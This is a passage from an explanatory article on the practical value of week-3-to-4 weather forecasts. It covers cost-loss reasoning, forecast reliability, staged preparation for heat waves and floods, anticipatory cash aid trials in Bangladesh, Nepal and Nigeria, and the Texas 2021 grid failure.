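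Halving the error of a day-ahead forecast is also a far larger improvement than PBC's gain for temperature, which removes a further 2 to 4% of climatology's error. Shrader and colleagues found that their results held when they included forecasts three days ahead, but they write that the effect of longer-range forecasts on mortality is "not well known".

*Evaluation of an Early-Warning System for Heat Wave-Related Mortality in Europe* comes closer to the right range of lead times. It used a statistical model to estimate the chance that deaths would pass an emergency threshold in the first half of August 2003. Given the observed temperatures, the model correctly and confidently predicted that deaths would pass the threshold across most of Spain, France and northern Italy. The study then replaced those temperatures with forecasts made 1 to 18 days ahead, and one and three months ahead. PBC's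 tests begin at day 19, so most of its range falls between the lead times the study tested. A test on one heat wave also can't show how often such a system would give false alarms.

### Does 27% mean 27%?

The cost-loss rule works only if the probabilities are reliable, meaning that events given a 27% chance happen about 27% of the time. If they happen only 22% of the time, the contractor who moves the job expecting to gain an average of $2,000 will lose an average of $3,000 instead.

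Checking this means collecting all the forecasts of about 27% and counting how many came true. Grouping them by outcome instead would be misleading, as it is in the flood test. Shrader and colleagues found that day-ahead forecasts were on average too cool on days that turned out very hot, but the average error was zero when they grouped the days by forecast temperature.

Meteorologists usually present this check as a reliability diagram, which plots the forecast probability against how often the event happened. Guan and colleagues' April preprint doesn't include one, but its maps of the average bias in each quintile show that PBC reduces the bias of ECMWF's temperature and rainfall forecasts more than the centre's own correction does. That is encouraging, but a forecast with no average bias can still be unreliable.

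Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance half the time and a 30% chance the other half. The event happens after 14% of the 10% forecasts and 26% of the 30% forecasts. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 20%, so the forecasts have no overall bias, and their skill is slightly positive. But someone who pays $28,000 to prevent a $100,000 loss whenever the forecast is 30% expects to gain $2,000 each time and instead loses $2,000 on average.

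PBC will probably do fairly well, because Persistence++ moderates overconfident forecasts. But Debias++ does not, so some overconfidence could remain in the average of the two. Mouatadid and colleagues call this kind of correction critical for "reliable, sector-specific decision support", but that is a description of its purpose, not a measurement of how often a 27% forecast came true.

A user can't confirm a two-point advantage from experience, because estimating the true frequency to within about one percentage point takes roughly 2,000 independent forecasts. It is therefore sensible to act only when the probability is well above the cost-loss ratio. With the forecasts in the table above, a contractor who waited for a 35% chance would act in two or three weeks a year, and would still save money on average if the true chance were 30%.

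### Act now or wait?

The contractor has another option, which is to wait for the ten-day forecast. Suppose that forecast will put the chance of a wet week at either 60% or 10%. For today's 27% to be right, the higher figure has to come up 34% of the time:

0.34 × 60% + 0.66 × 10% = 27%

If the contractor can still move the job for $25,000 at that point, waiting is much better. The contractor would move the job at 60%, for an average gain of $35,000, and do nothing at 10%. The expected gain from waiting is 0.34 × $35,000 = $11,900, compared with $2,000 from moving the job today. Waiting is still better if a late move costs twice as much.

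The answer changes if acting later prevents less of the loss. If moving the job at ten days' notice saves only half the loss, waiting is worth $1,700, and acting now is slightly better. If a late move is impossible, waiting is worth nothing. Winn's example of bringing extra gas into Texas before the 2021 storms may be such a case, because trucks and fuel take time to arrange.

Planners can often take a partial step now and decide on the rest later. Suppose the contractor needs a reservation to move the job late, but can reserve another week now for $10,000 and pay the remaining $15,000 only if the ten-day forecast is bad.

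| Choice three to four weeks ahead | Expected gain at 27% |
|---|---|
| Move the job now | $2,000 |
| Wait, with the same move available later | $11,900 |
| Wait, if a late move saves only half the loss | $1,700 |
| Reserve now and decide at ten days | $5,300 |

At the usual 20% chance, and with the same two possible ten-day forecasts, the reservation would lose $1,000 on average. The week-4 forecast therefore makes the reservation worthwhile, and the ten-day forecast keeps the contractor from paying the full price unnecessarily. The strongest case for using forecasts weeks ahead is that they can help people decide when to pay for the ability to act later.

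According to Shrader and colleagues, better short-range forecasts can make longer-range ones less necessary, because people who can change their plans at the last minute don't need to commit early. But better short-range forecasts can also make early commitments more attractive. For example, a household might get more from an air conditioner if its members can also count on rescheduling their work to avoid the heat outdoors. It is unknown which effect is larger for forecasts in weeks 3 and 4.

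### Studies of economic value

Few studies have calculated what subseasonal forecasts are worth to real users. *The Value Add of Tailored Seasonal Forecast Information for Industry Decision Making* notes a shortage of published assessments that look closely at how organisations decide. It reports on 12 EU-funded case studies of subseasonal and seasonal forecasts in energy and water, which companies and researchers designed together. The teams could quantify the forecasts' value in eight of the 12, using econometric models in five and cost-loss analysis and avoided costs in three.

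Research on farming gives a rough estimate of the economic value of forecasts at this range. Stefano Materia and colleagues studied forecasts of spring cold spells, which can damage crops. With notice, a farmer can cover plants or install anti-frost turbines, and a trader can fix a price before the cold arrives. In Technology Networks' *Cloud With a Scattering of Hazelnuts*, Materia puts the economic value of forecasts two weeks ahead at around 60%, and the gain from forecasts three to six weeks ahead at up to 20%.

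If both figures are shares of what a perfect forecast would save, the 20% is close to the best case in the table above. That case applied to users whose cost-loss ratio matched the usual frequency of the event, so most farms would then gain less. Materia also compares using the forecasts with taking no action. For a grower who can protect a valuable crop cheaply, the fair comparison is with protecting it every year, and the forecast would save less relative to that.

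Dorrington, Finney and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the usefulness of European subseasonal forecasts*, measured value more directly. They combined subseasonal temperature forecasts with actual French electricity prices and demand to calculate what the forecasts were worth to companies trading power. They also estimated the traders' cost-loss ratios from the same data and compared the result with the simpler measure of potential economic value. Unlike a global skill score, their method accounts for forecast errors costing traders more when demand is high and power is expensive.

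A power company could repeat that calculation with PBC, since past forecasts, prices and demand are all on record. In their preprint, Guan and colleagues measured improvements in skill but not in money. Traders are also better placed than most to use small changes in the odds, because they make many similar decisions, can take a small position and can reverse it the next day. The same two-point advantage is of little use to an emergency office deciding whether to spend its only reserve.

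## What can be done in the weeks before a heat wave or a flood?

Three or four weeks before a possible heat wave or flood, planners can check equipment, update lists, order supplies and arrange staff. They can usually leave evacuations, closures and cash payments until later forecasts confirm the danger. Aid agencies already work in stages like these. But most of the flood and heat programmes with published results started ten days or less before the event, so their results don't show what a forecast for week 3 or 4 would add.

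### Ready, set, go

The Red Cross and the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) at Columbia University developed a staged approach called "Ready-Set-Go". Usually, a seasonal outlook starts the "ready" stage, in which an agency reviews its plans and trains volunteers. A forecast for a few weeks ahead starts "set", when the agency alerts those volunteers and moves supplies into place. A forecast for the next few days starts "go", when people evacuate or receive aid. In *New research highlights applications for 'sub-seasonal forecasts'*, Gawthrop suggests that the approach could also suit farming and other sectors.

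Each stage costs more than the one before, and the agency can stop if the outlook improves. Suppose preparation costs $20,000, the full response costs $500,000, and one alert in six leads to a full response. Six alerts would then cost $620,000, compared with $3 million if the agency responded fully to all six.

The Red Cross made an early attempt at acting on forecasts in West Africa in 2008. Its disaster manager there used a seasonal forecast of extreme rain to launch an emergency appeal, which Arame Tall, who worked in the regional office, describes in *Climate Forecasts Improve Humanitarian Decision Making in West Africa* as the first in the movement's history based on such a forecast. The office also trained extra volunteers and told response teams across the region to stand ready.

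The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, did something similar in Guatemala in 2024. A long-range outlook prompted IRC to start contingency planning, according to its *Follow the Forecast* (2025). GloFAS, a European system that forecasts river floods worldwide, first showed a flood risk on 8 June. The risk had grown rapidly by 11 June, and IRC then started its response.

A forecast for week 3 or 4 is most useful for steps that take longer than ten days and cost too much to repeat every season. A city that floods every monsoon should clear its drains every spring, whatever the forecast. Opening a shelter takes only a day or two, so a week-4 forecast helps little with that decision.

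### Heat

On 21 April 2024, the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society activated a heat plan in Dhaka for the first time, for heat expected from 28 to 30 April. The plan has two triggers, according to *Heatwaves*, a case study from the Feinstein International Center at Tufts University. The society prepares when forecasts five to seven days ahead show at least 38 °C on two consecutive days, taking humidity into account, and acts when forecasts two to three days ahead still show this.

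More than 250 volunteers took part. The society opened three temporary cooling centres with shade, drinking water and paramedics, and gave selected households about $40 each, or 10% more if a member was disabled. Outdoor workers received water, caps, umbrellas and oral rehydration salts. The international Red Cross federation allocated about 500,000 Swiss francs, and the programme reached more than 300,000 people in the city. That is less than two francs per person, so most must have received something small, such as water or a leaflet.

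The Dhaka plan has no stage at four weeks. An interviewee told the Feinstein researchers that people knew from the previous year that a heat wave would probably come in about a month and a half, "but we are still not doing anything for that". The table adds an earlier stage and covers hospitals and power supply, which the Dhaka plan leaves out. The table's two earlier columns are suggestions, and nobody has evaluated them together.

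| | Four weeks before | Two weeks before | Three days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Limit new leave for the week, ask who could work extra shifts | Put extra staff on call, check stocks of fluids | Call staff in, postpone some routine treatment |
| Cooling centres | Choose buildings, repair air conditioning | Assign staff, deliver water | Open, and extend hours into the night |
| People at risk | Update addresses and phone numbers | Give each person a named caller | Call or visit every day |
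| Power supply | Move maintenance out of the week | Finish repairs, return equipment to service | Ask large users to cut demand at the peak |
| Outdoor work | Agree on alternative hours with employers | Order water and shade, publish a draft schedule | Start earlier, add breaks, stop at midday |

Three of these steps usually need more than ten days. Many hospitals set their rosters several weeks ahead, and changing them late means paying overtime or cancelling leave. A power company may need weeks to reschedule work on a large plant or transmission line because contractors and parts are already booked. Preparing lists of vulnerable people also takes time because someone has to get each person's agreement and check who has moved or died. Repairing a cooling centre's air conditioning can take just as long if a part is missing. Everything else in the table can wait for the ten-day forecast.

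Scheduling power plant maintenance is probably the best use of a week-4 heat forecast. Companies avoid taking plants out of service in midsummer, so the danger is an unusually hot week in spring or autumn, when several plants may be shut at once. Moving one repair by a week often costs little, but a company that keeps postponing repairs will eventually have more breakdowns.

Hannah Nissan, a researcher at IRI, told Gawthrop that heat waves would be "a great test case" for warnings at this range, because many of the precautions are cheap and do no harm if the heat doesn't come. Nissan added that many places still need to teach people that heat is dangerous before a forecast at any range can help them.

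The right threshold also depends on the place. In Argentina, researchers compared temperatures with deaths and set separate alert levels for each city. Further from the equator, heat arrives as a distinct spell of several days under a stationary high-pressure system. Much of the tropics doesn't follow this pattern, so a plan triggered by a "heat wave" may work poorly there.

There is little evidence that heat plans save lives. The Feinstein researchers cite work suggesting that warnings alone may not reduce deaths, and a British review that found no studies measuring people's health after they used a cooling centre. In Dhaka, about 94% of households surveyed afterwards said they had taken steps to protect themselves, but nobody has published an evaluation of whether fewer people fell ill. A city that adds a four-week stage should therefore record hospital admissions and deaths from the start,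 so that it can evaluate the effect on people's health.

### Floods

Flood preparations depend more on local geography, and some can cause losses. This timeline assumes a river flood, which gives more notice than a flash flood.

| | Four weeks before | Two weeks before | Three days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drains and pumps | Test pumps, clear the worst blockages | Finish clearing, check again | Station crews at pumps and screens |
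| Relief supplies | Count stocks, order what is missing | Move supplies to high ground near the area | Hand them out |
| Crops | Arrange labour, drying space and storage | Harvest ripe fields on the lowest land | Move grain and animals |
| Cash payments | Check names and test accounts | Confirm funding, call households | Have payments completed |
| Reservoirs | Release only water that is likely to be replaced | Release more if river forecasts agree | Follow flood rules, warn people downstream |

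Drain clearing is easy to justify because a clear drain stays useful after a false alarm. Moving supplies costs more, but the agency still has them if the flood doesn't come. A week-4 forecast can't show which district will flood, so the agency should avoid putting all its supplies in one district.

Harvesting rice early is harder to plan weeks ahead, because cutting it a week before it is ripe lowers the yield somewhat and cutting it a month early may leave it worthless. Four weeks before a predicted flood, a farmer can sensibly book a threshing machine but should rarely start cutting. The farmer can then use the ten-day forecast to decide which fields to harvest.

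### When a reservoir is lowered and the rain fails

Preparing a reservoir for a flood can cause a water shortage. A full reservoir can't hold back a flood, so the operator needs to release water before the rain. If the rain doesn't come, farms, cities and power stations lose water they were counting on.

Suppose a reservoir has room for another 50 million cubic metres of water, and a severe storm would bring 120 million. The operator would need to release 70 million beforehand. If the river below can safely carry an extra 100 cubic metres per second, the release takes about eight days, and a ten-day forecast gives just enough notice. If the river can carry only an extra 40, the release takes about 20 days, so the operator would have to start before a ten-day forecast could show the storm, using a forecast for week 3.

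But three weeks ahead, the chance of such a storm might be 12%. An operator who released the full amount at every 12% forecast would do so unnecessarily 88% of the time. That water, 70 million cubic metres, could irrigate about 10,000 hectares for a season, at 7,000 cubic metres per hectare. Early in the rainy season, ordinary rain would probably replace it, but at the end of the season there might be no more rain until the following year.

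The operator can compromise by releasing only what the reservoir will probably regain. Suppose that in nine years out of ten, inflow over the following month exceeds what users need by at least 15 million cubic metres. The operator releases that much on the week-3 forecast, through the turbines if possible to generate electricity. If the ten-day forecast confirms the storm, ten more days of releases into the narrow river remove another 35 million. The reservoir is then 20 million cubic metres short of the room it needs, compared with 35 million if the operator had waited. Downstream towns might still flood, but less badly, and if the storm doesn't come, the reservoir will have lost no more than 15 million cubic metres to the early release.

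River models can't use PBC's odds, so a hydrologist would have to work from the individual ensemble runs. Dam operators also need legal permission, since many reservoirs have fixed rules for how full they may be on each date.

Releasing water from a dam too late can make a flood worse. IRC's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) describes the severe floods of 2022 in Adamawa state, north-eastern Nigeria, which followed heavy rain, an overflow of the Benue River and a spill from the Lagdo dam across the border in Cameroon. Any plan for early releases has to include people downstream, even when they live in another country.

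### How agencies agree on triggers and money

Anticipatory action is aid delivered before a forecast disaster, under a plan in which the partners have already agreed which forecast will trigger it, what each organisation will do, and who will pay. Without such an agreement, an agency that sees a worrying forecast may spend the remaining days writing proposals and looking for donors.

To choose the trigger, planners decide how severe an event to plan for, such as a flood that happens once in five years. They then apply possible triggers to past forecasts and count the floods caught, the floods missed and the false alarms. Setting the trigger at a lower probability catches more floods but also releases money more often when no flood follows. Donors have to accept that trade-off before the season starts, because they can't renegotiate it when the trigger is reached.

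A single probability threshold won't suit every stage or place. Thompson and Gibbins (2026) surveyed and interviewed practitioners about acting on uncertain forecasts, and they point out that uncertainty varies with the event, the lead time and the region. Bangladesh's national cyclone plan allows for this by combining lead time, likelihood and expected severity. According to the Feinstein International Center's *Storms and flooding*, the plan's likelihood bands run from under 25% more than five days ahead to over 75% at 36 to 48 hours, and the three factors together determine whether organisations monitor, prepare or act. The government accepts some false alarms under what it calls a "no regret" principle.

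Such plans have become common. In 2025, agencies activated them 146 times in 54 countries, released almost $120 million and reached 9.6 million people, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). The money released averaged about $12 per person reached, although a single activation may give some people cash and others only a warning or a health service. The number of active plans rose from 154 to 262 in a year, and most cover floods, droughts and tropical storms.

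### Bangladesh, July 2020

The 2020 floods along Bangladesh's Jamuna River were the country's second highest since 1989 and its second longest since 1998. They were also the first large test of a UN plan that released money based on a forecast. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the plan worked.

The first trigger was a forecast, about ten days ahead, of a more than 50% chance that the river would exceed a one-in-five-year flow for three days in a row. Forecasts met this condition on 4 July, and the World Food Programme (WFP) then began phoning households on existing lists of vulnerable people to check their details. The second trigger came on 11 July, when the five-day forecast put the river at least 85 centimetres above the government's danger level. That released money from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund.

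WFP sent the first payments on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the main river gauge. Each household got 4,500 taka (about $53), enough for roughly two weeks of food. The water peaked later in many villages, so the money arrived an average of seven days before the local peak. After the previous severe flood, in 2019, cash from the same fund took about 100 days to arrive.

WFP aimed to reach 40,000 households and contacted 38,000, but paid only 23,434. To save time, it had hired a single mobile-money company, bKash, and it excluded households whose bKash accounts were inactive or whose details were wrong. Owners can usually reactivate an account by calling the company or visiting an agent.

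A forecast for week 3 or 4 might have helped most here. With two more weeks, WFP could have told thousands of households to fix their accounts, or signed up a second payment company, without committing any of the money for payments. If it had the staff, it could also do this before every monsoon without waiting for a forecast. The forecast would be most useful for choosing which districts to check first.

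Pople and colleagues used the excluded households for comparison. They surveyed 9,038 households by phone about three months after the payments.

| Outcome | Without the payment | With the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Bought food before the flood | 38% | 42% |
| Lost small livestock | 31% | 28% |
| Children ate three meals the previous day | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

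The improvements were modest but broad, and they came from a single payment, worth two weeks of food, in a flood that lasted more than a month. In a smaller survey at five months, 29% of households that had not received the payment recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without eating during the flood. Households that had received it were 62% less likely to report this, which implies that about 11% of them did.

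The comparison was not randomised. People with working accounts were slightly better educated and may have differed in ways the survey missed, such as income. Pople and colleagues found similar welfare gains among people with no schooling, so education probably does not explain the gains. A larger limitation is that the comparison households received no payment from the programme, so the study shows that cash helped, but not whether cash before the flood worked better than cash soon after it.

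The researchers also tested whether each extra day of notice helped. Children's meals and life satisfaction seemed to improve slightly, but neither result was statistically significant after they corrected for testing eight outcomes. Extra days made no clear difference to how many precautions households took. These results weaken the case for sending cash weeks ahead instead of days, although almost all the payments in that analysis came within a few weeks of the peak.

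### Trials that compared early and late cash

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of payment timing by randomly assigning villages to early or late payments of the same size. The study covered 138 villages in Nepal in 2022 and 300 in Bangladesh in 2024. The late groups received their money about six weeks after the flood peak in Nepal and a month after it in Bangladesh.

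Before the late groups were paid, the early groups ate slightly better than they did, scoring 2.4% higher on a standard food index, and relied less on measures such as skipping meals. They were also less depressed and more satisfied with life. Most of these differences disappeared once the late groups had their money. Christian and colleagues count this as an overall gain, because the early groups had an easier first month and were no worse off afterwards.

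That conclusion is reasonable, but it supports fast aid more than forecasting. In Nepal, the river peaked on 9 October and the first anticipatory payments went out on 11 October, so a river gauge could have triggered them equally well. In Bangladesh, the early payments arrived two days before the peak. Both programmes chose all recipients before the flood. In ordinary use, an agency that pays early will pay some people who stay dry and miss others who are flooded, and the trial did not measure the effect of these errors.

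In its Nigerian trial, IRC gave households much more time. It randomly divided 1,450 households in flood-prone communities into two equal groups and gave each household $400, far more than in the other trials. One group received the money on 27 and 28 July 2022, after a local monitoring system showed high water and a high probability of flooding. The other received it on 7 November, after the flood.

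Households that received cash early were more likely to harvest early, store food and evacuate. They also invested more in farm equipment and livestock, and were less likely to sell assets or borrow to meet basic needs. All the households received flood warnings, so the extra preparation probably came largely from having money, although the payment may have made the warning more convincing. In December the two groups had similar food security, even though the late group had received its cash only a month before and the early group more than four months before, so spending sooner had not left the early group worse off.

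The cash payments in Nigeria are the best evidence here that giving people money several weeks before a flood can change what they do before it arrives. But river conditions triggered those payments, rather than a rainfall forecast for week 4. A programme that relied on such a forecast would have many more false alarms.

GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, acted on a false alarm in Mozambique during Cyclone Freddy. According to its account of the pilot, it responded to river forecasts by sending $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages, about $940,000 in all, but severe floods never reached those villages. The money still went to poor families, so the false alarm wasted less than an unnecessary evacuation would have. However, the payments left less money for people who were flooded elsewhere.

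In Nigeria in 2024, the charity GiveDirectly enrolled 38,000 people in advance and sent early cash to 3,250 of them, according to its own account. It used a threshold of 20% of a community's area being forecast to flood. A subseasonal outlook could guide such early enrolment at little risk.

Cash has stronger evidence behind it than some other kinds of early aid. The Feinstein researchers describe a Ugandan programme that gave out soap, water containers and purification tablets before a forecast flood in 2015. An evaluation found no change in reported diarrhoea. Evaluations of flood programmes in Bangladesh in 2017 and Mozambique in 2022 also found no effect on health. Small studies can miss real benefits, but an agency shouldn't assume that a hygiene kit works better because it arrives early.

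### Weeks ahead or days ahead?

Little of the evidence from these programmes comes from cases where a forecast two to six weeks ahead, the range PBC covers, started the main action. Descriptions of anticipatory action often obscure this by grouping the programmes together regardless of what started the main action.

| Case | What started the main action | Notice or timing |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh floods, 2020 | River forecasts | Ten days for preparation, five for cash |
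| Nepal floods, 2022 | River forecast | Cash from two days after the peak |
| Nigeria floods, 2022 | River conditions and flood probability | Cash in July, before peak flooding |
| Dhaka heat, 2024 | Temperature forecast | Seven days |
| Bangladesh floods, 2024 | River forecasts | Cash two days before the peak |
| Guatemala floods, 2024 | River forecast, after a long-range outlook started planning | Days |
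| Southern African drought, 2023–24 | Seasonal forecasts | Months |

WFP's flood payments in Somalia in 2024 are also a short-range case. They arrived up to eight days before the floods, according to allAfrica's *COP30*.

Drought is the main example of acting months ahead. ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory Action* (2025) reports that early aid for the 2023–24 drought in southern Africa reached people six to ten months sooner than ordinary aid and had an estimated 30% net benefit over it. The estimate comes from agencies involved in the work and isn't based on a randomised trial. Drought also develops slowly enough for an agency to correct a mistake, so the result provides little evidence about floods.

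None of the programmes in the table released its main aid based on a forecast for week 3 or 4. GiveDirectly planned a larger trial for 2026 in northern Bangladesh, covering more than 100,000 families, according to The Xylom. The trial may at least show how much it helps to give people cash before a flood.

### Texas, February 2021

Winn cites the Texas power failure of February 2021, in which at least 246 people died, as a disaster that earlier notice could have made less severe. It involved cold rather than heat or floods, but the question of what people would have done with the extra weeks is the same.

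A sudden stratospheric warming in early January 2021 had raised the odds of cold outbreaks somewhere in the northern mid-latitudes over the following weeks. But the tropical Pacific was in its cool phase, La Niña, which usually favours mild winters in Texas. In mid-January a forecaster might reasonably have given Texas a somewhat higher chance than usual of a very cold week, but could not have predicted the collapse of its power system. February 2021 falls within PBC's nine-year test period, so researchers can check what the method would have forecast for that week.

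Short-range forecasts did give notice. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, told power companies on 8 February to prepare for the cold, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation by the federal energy regulator. The blackouts began a week later. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was out of service, nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT recorded that year, as FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports. (NERC oversees the reliability of the North American grid.)

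The extra truckloads of gas that Winn suggests could not have closed a gap of that size. A road tanker holds about 10,000 gallons of liquefied natural gas, which an efficient 1,000-megawatt plant would burn in about seven minutes. Fueling a tenth of the missing capacity for two days would have taken roughly 1,400 tankers traveling on roads covered in snow and ice, plus equipment to turn the liquid back into gas. Tankers might have kept a few hospitals or shelters supplied.

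Fuel was only part of the problem. FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* quotes the regulators' finding that 81% of the generating-unit outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures above the unit's own design limit, in cold that its owners had said it could withstand. More than 20 Texas power plants had no plan for winter conditions.

Gas production also fell. Freezing and bad weather caused 43.3% of the decline, and loss of electricity at gas facilities caused another 21.5%, according to FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations*. Some facilities lost power because utilities cut them off during the rolling blackouts. This left gas-fired power plants with less fuel, which worsened the electricity shortage.

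| Problem | What three or four more weeks could have changed |
|---|---|
| Plants without permanent winter protection | Temporary windbreaks and heaters at some sites; permanent work takes longer |
| Faulty heaters and insulation | Inspections and repairs at many plants |
| Frozen gas wells | Some insulation and antifreeze, but not at every well |
| Blackouts at gas facilities | Utilities could have listed them as critical and kept them connected |
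| Plants closed for maintenance | Crews could have finished or postponed some of the work |
| Homes without heat | Earlier planning for shelters and checks on people living alone |

Listing gas facilities as critical users would probably have been the cheapest of these steps, but companies and utilities could have done that, and most of the inspections, in any previous summer. A forecast can give managers a reason to do neglected work, but a modest rise in the odds of a cold week might not have persuaded companies that had already ignored stronger reasons.

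Cold weather endangered the US power system in 2011, 2014 and 2018, according to Utility Dive (2021), and regulators recommended winter preparations after the 2011 failure. Jeff Dennis of the trade group Advanced Energy Economy told the publication that such events can no longer be thought of as rare and unforeseeable.

Better household preparation might have saved some lives even if the grid had still failed. The Texas health department attributed about two-thirds of the deaths to exposure to extreme cold. Local officials could have spent several weeks finding heated buildings with generators and updating lists of people who depend on medical equipment, then opened the buildings once the forecast for the coming days was clear.

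After the storms, Texas passed laws requiring gas and electricity companies to protect equipment against winter weather, and its utility regulator adopted rules with tougher penalties, according to NBC DFW. Those measures protect the grid even when nobody forecasts a cold spell. They also make a forecast more useful, because a manager whose plant is already insulated can spend the extra weeks testing heaters and rescheduling maintenance.
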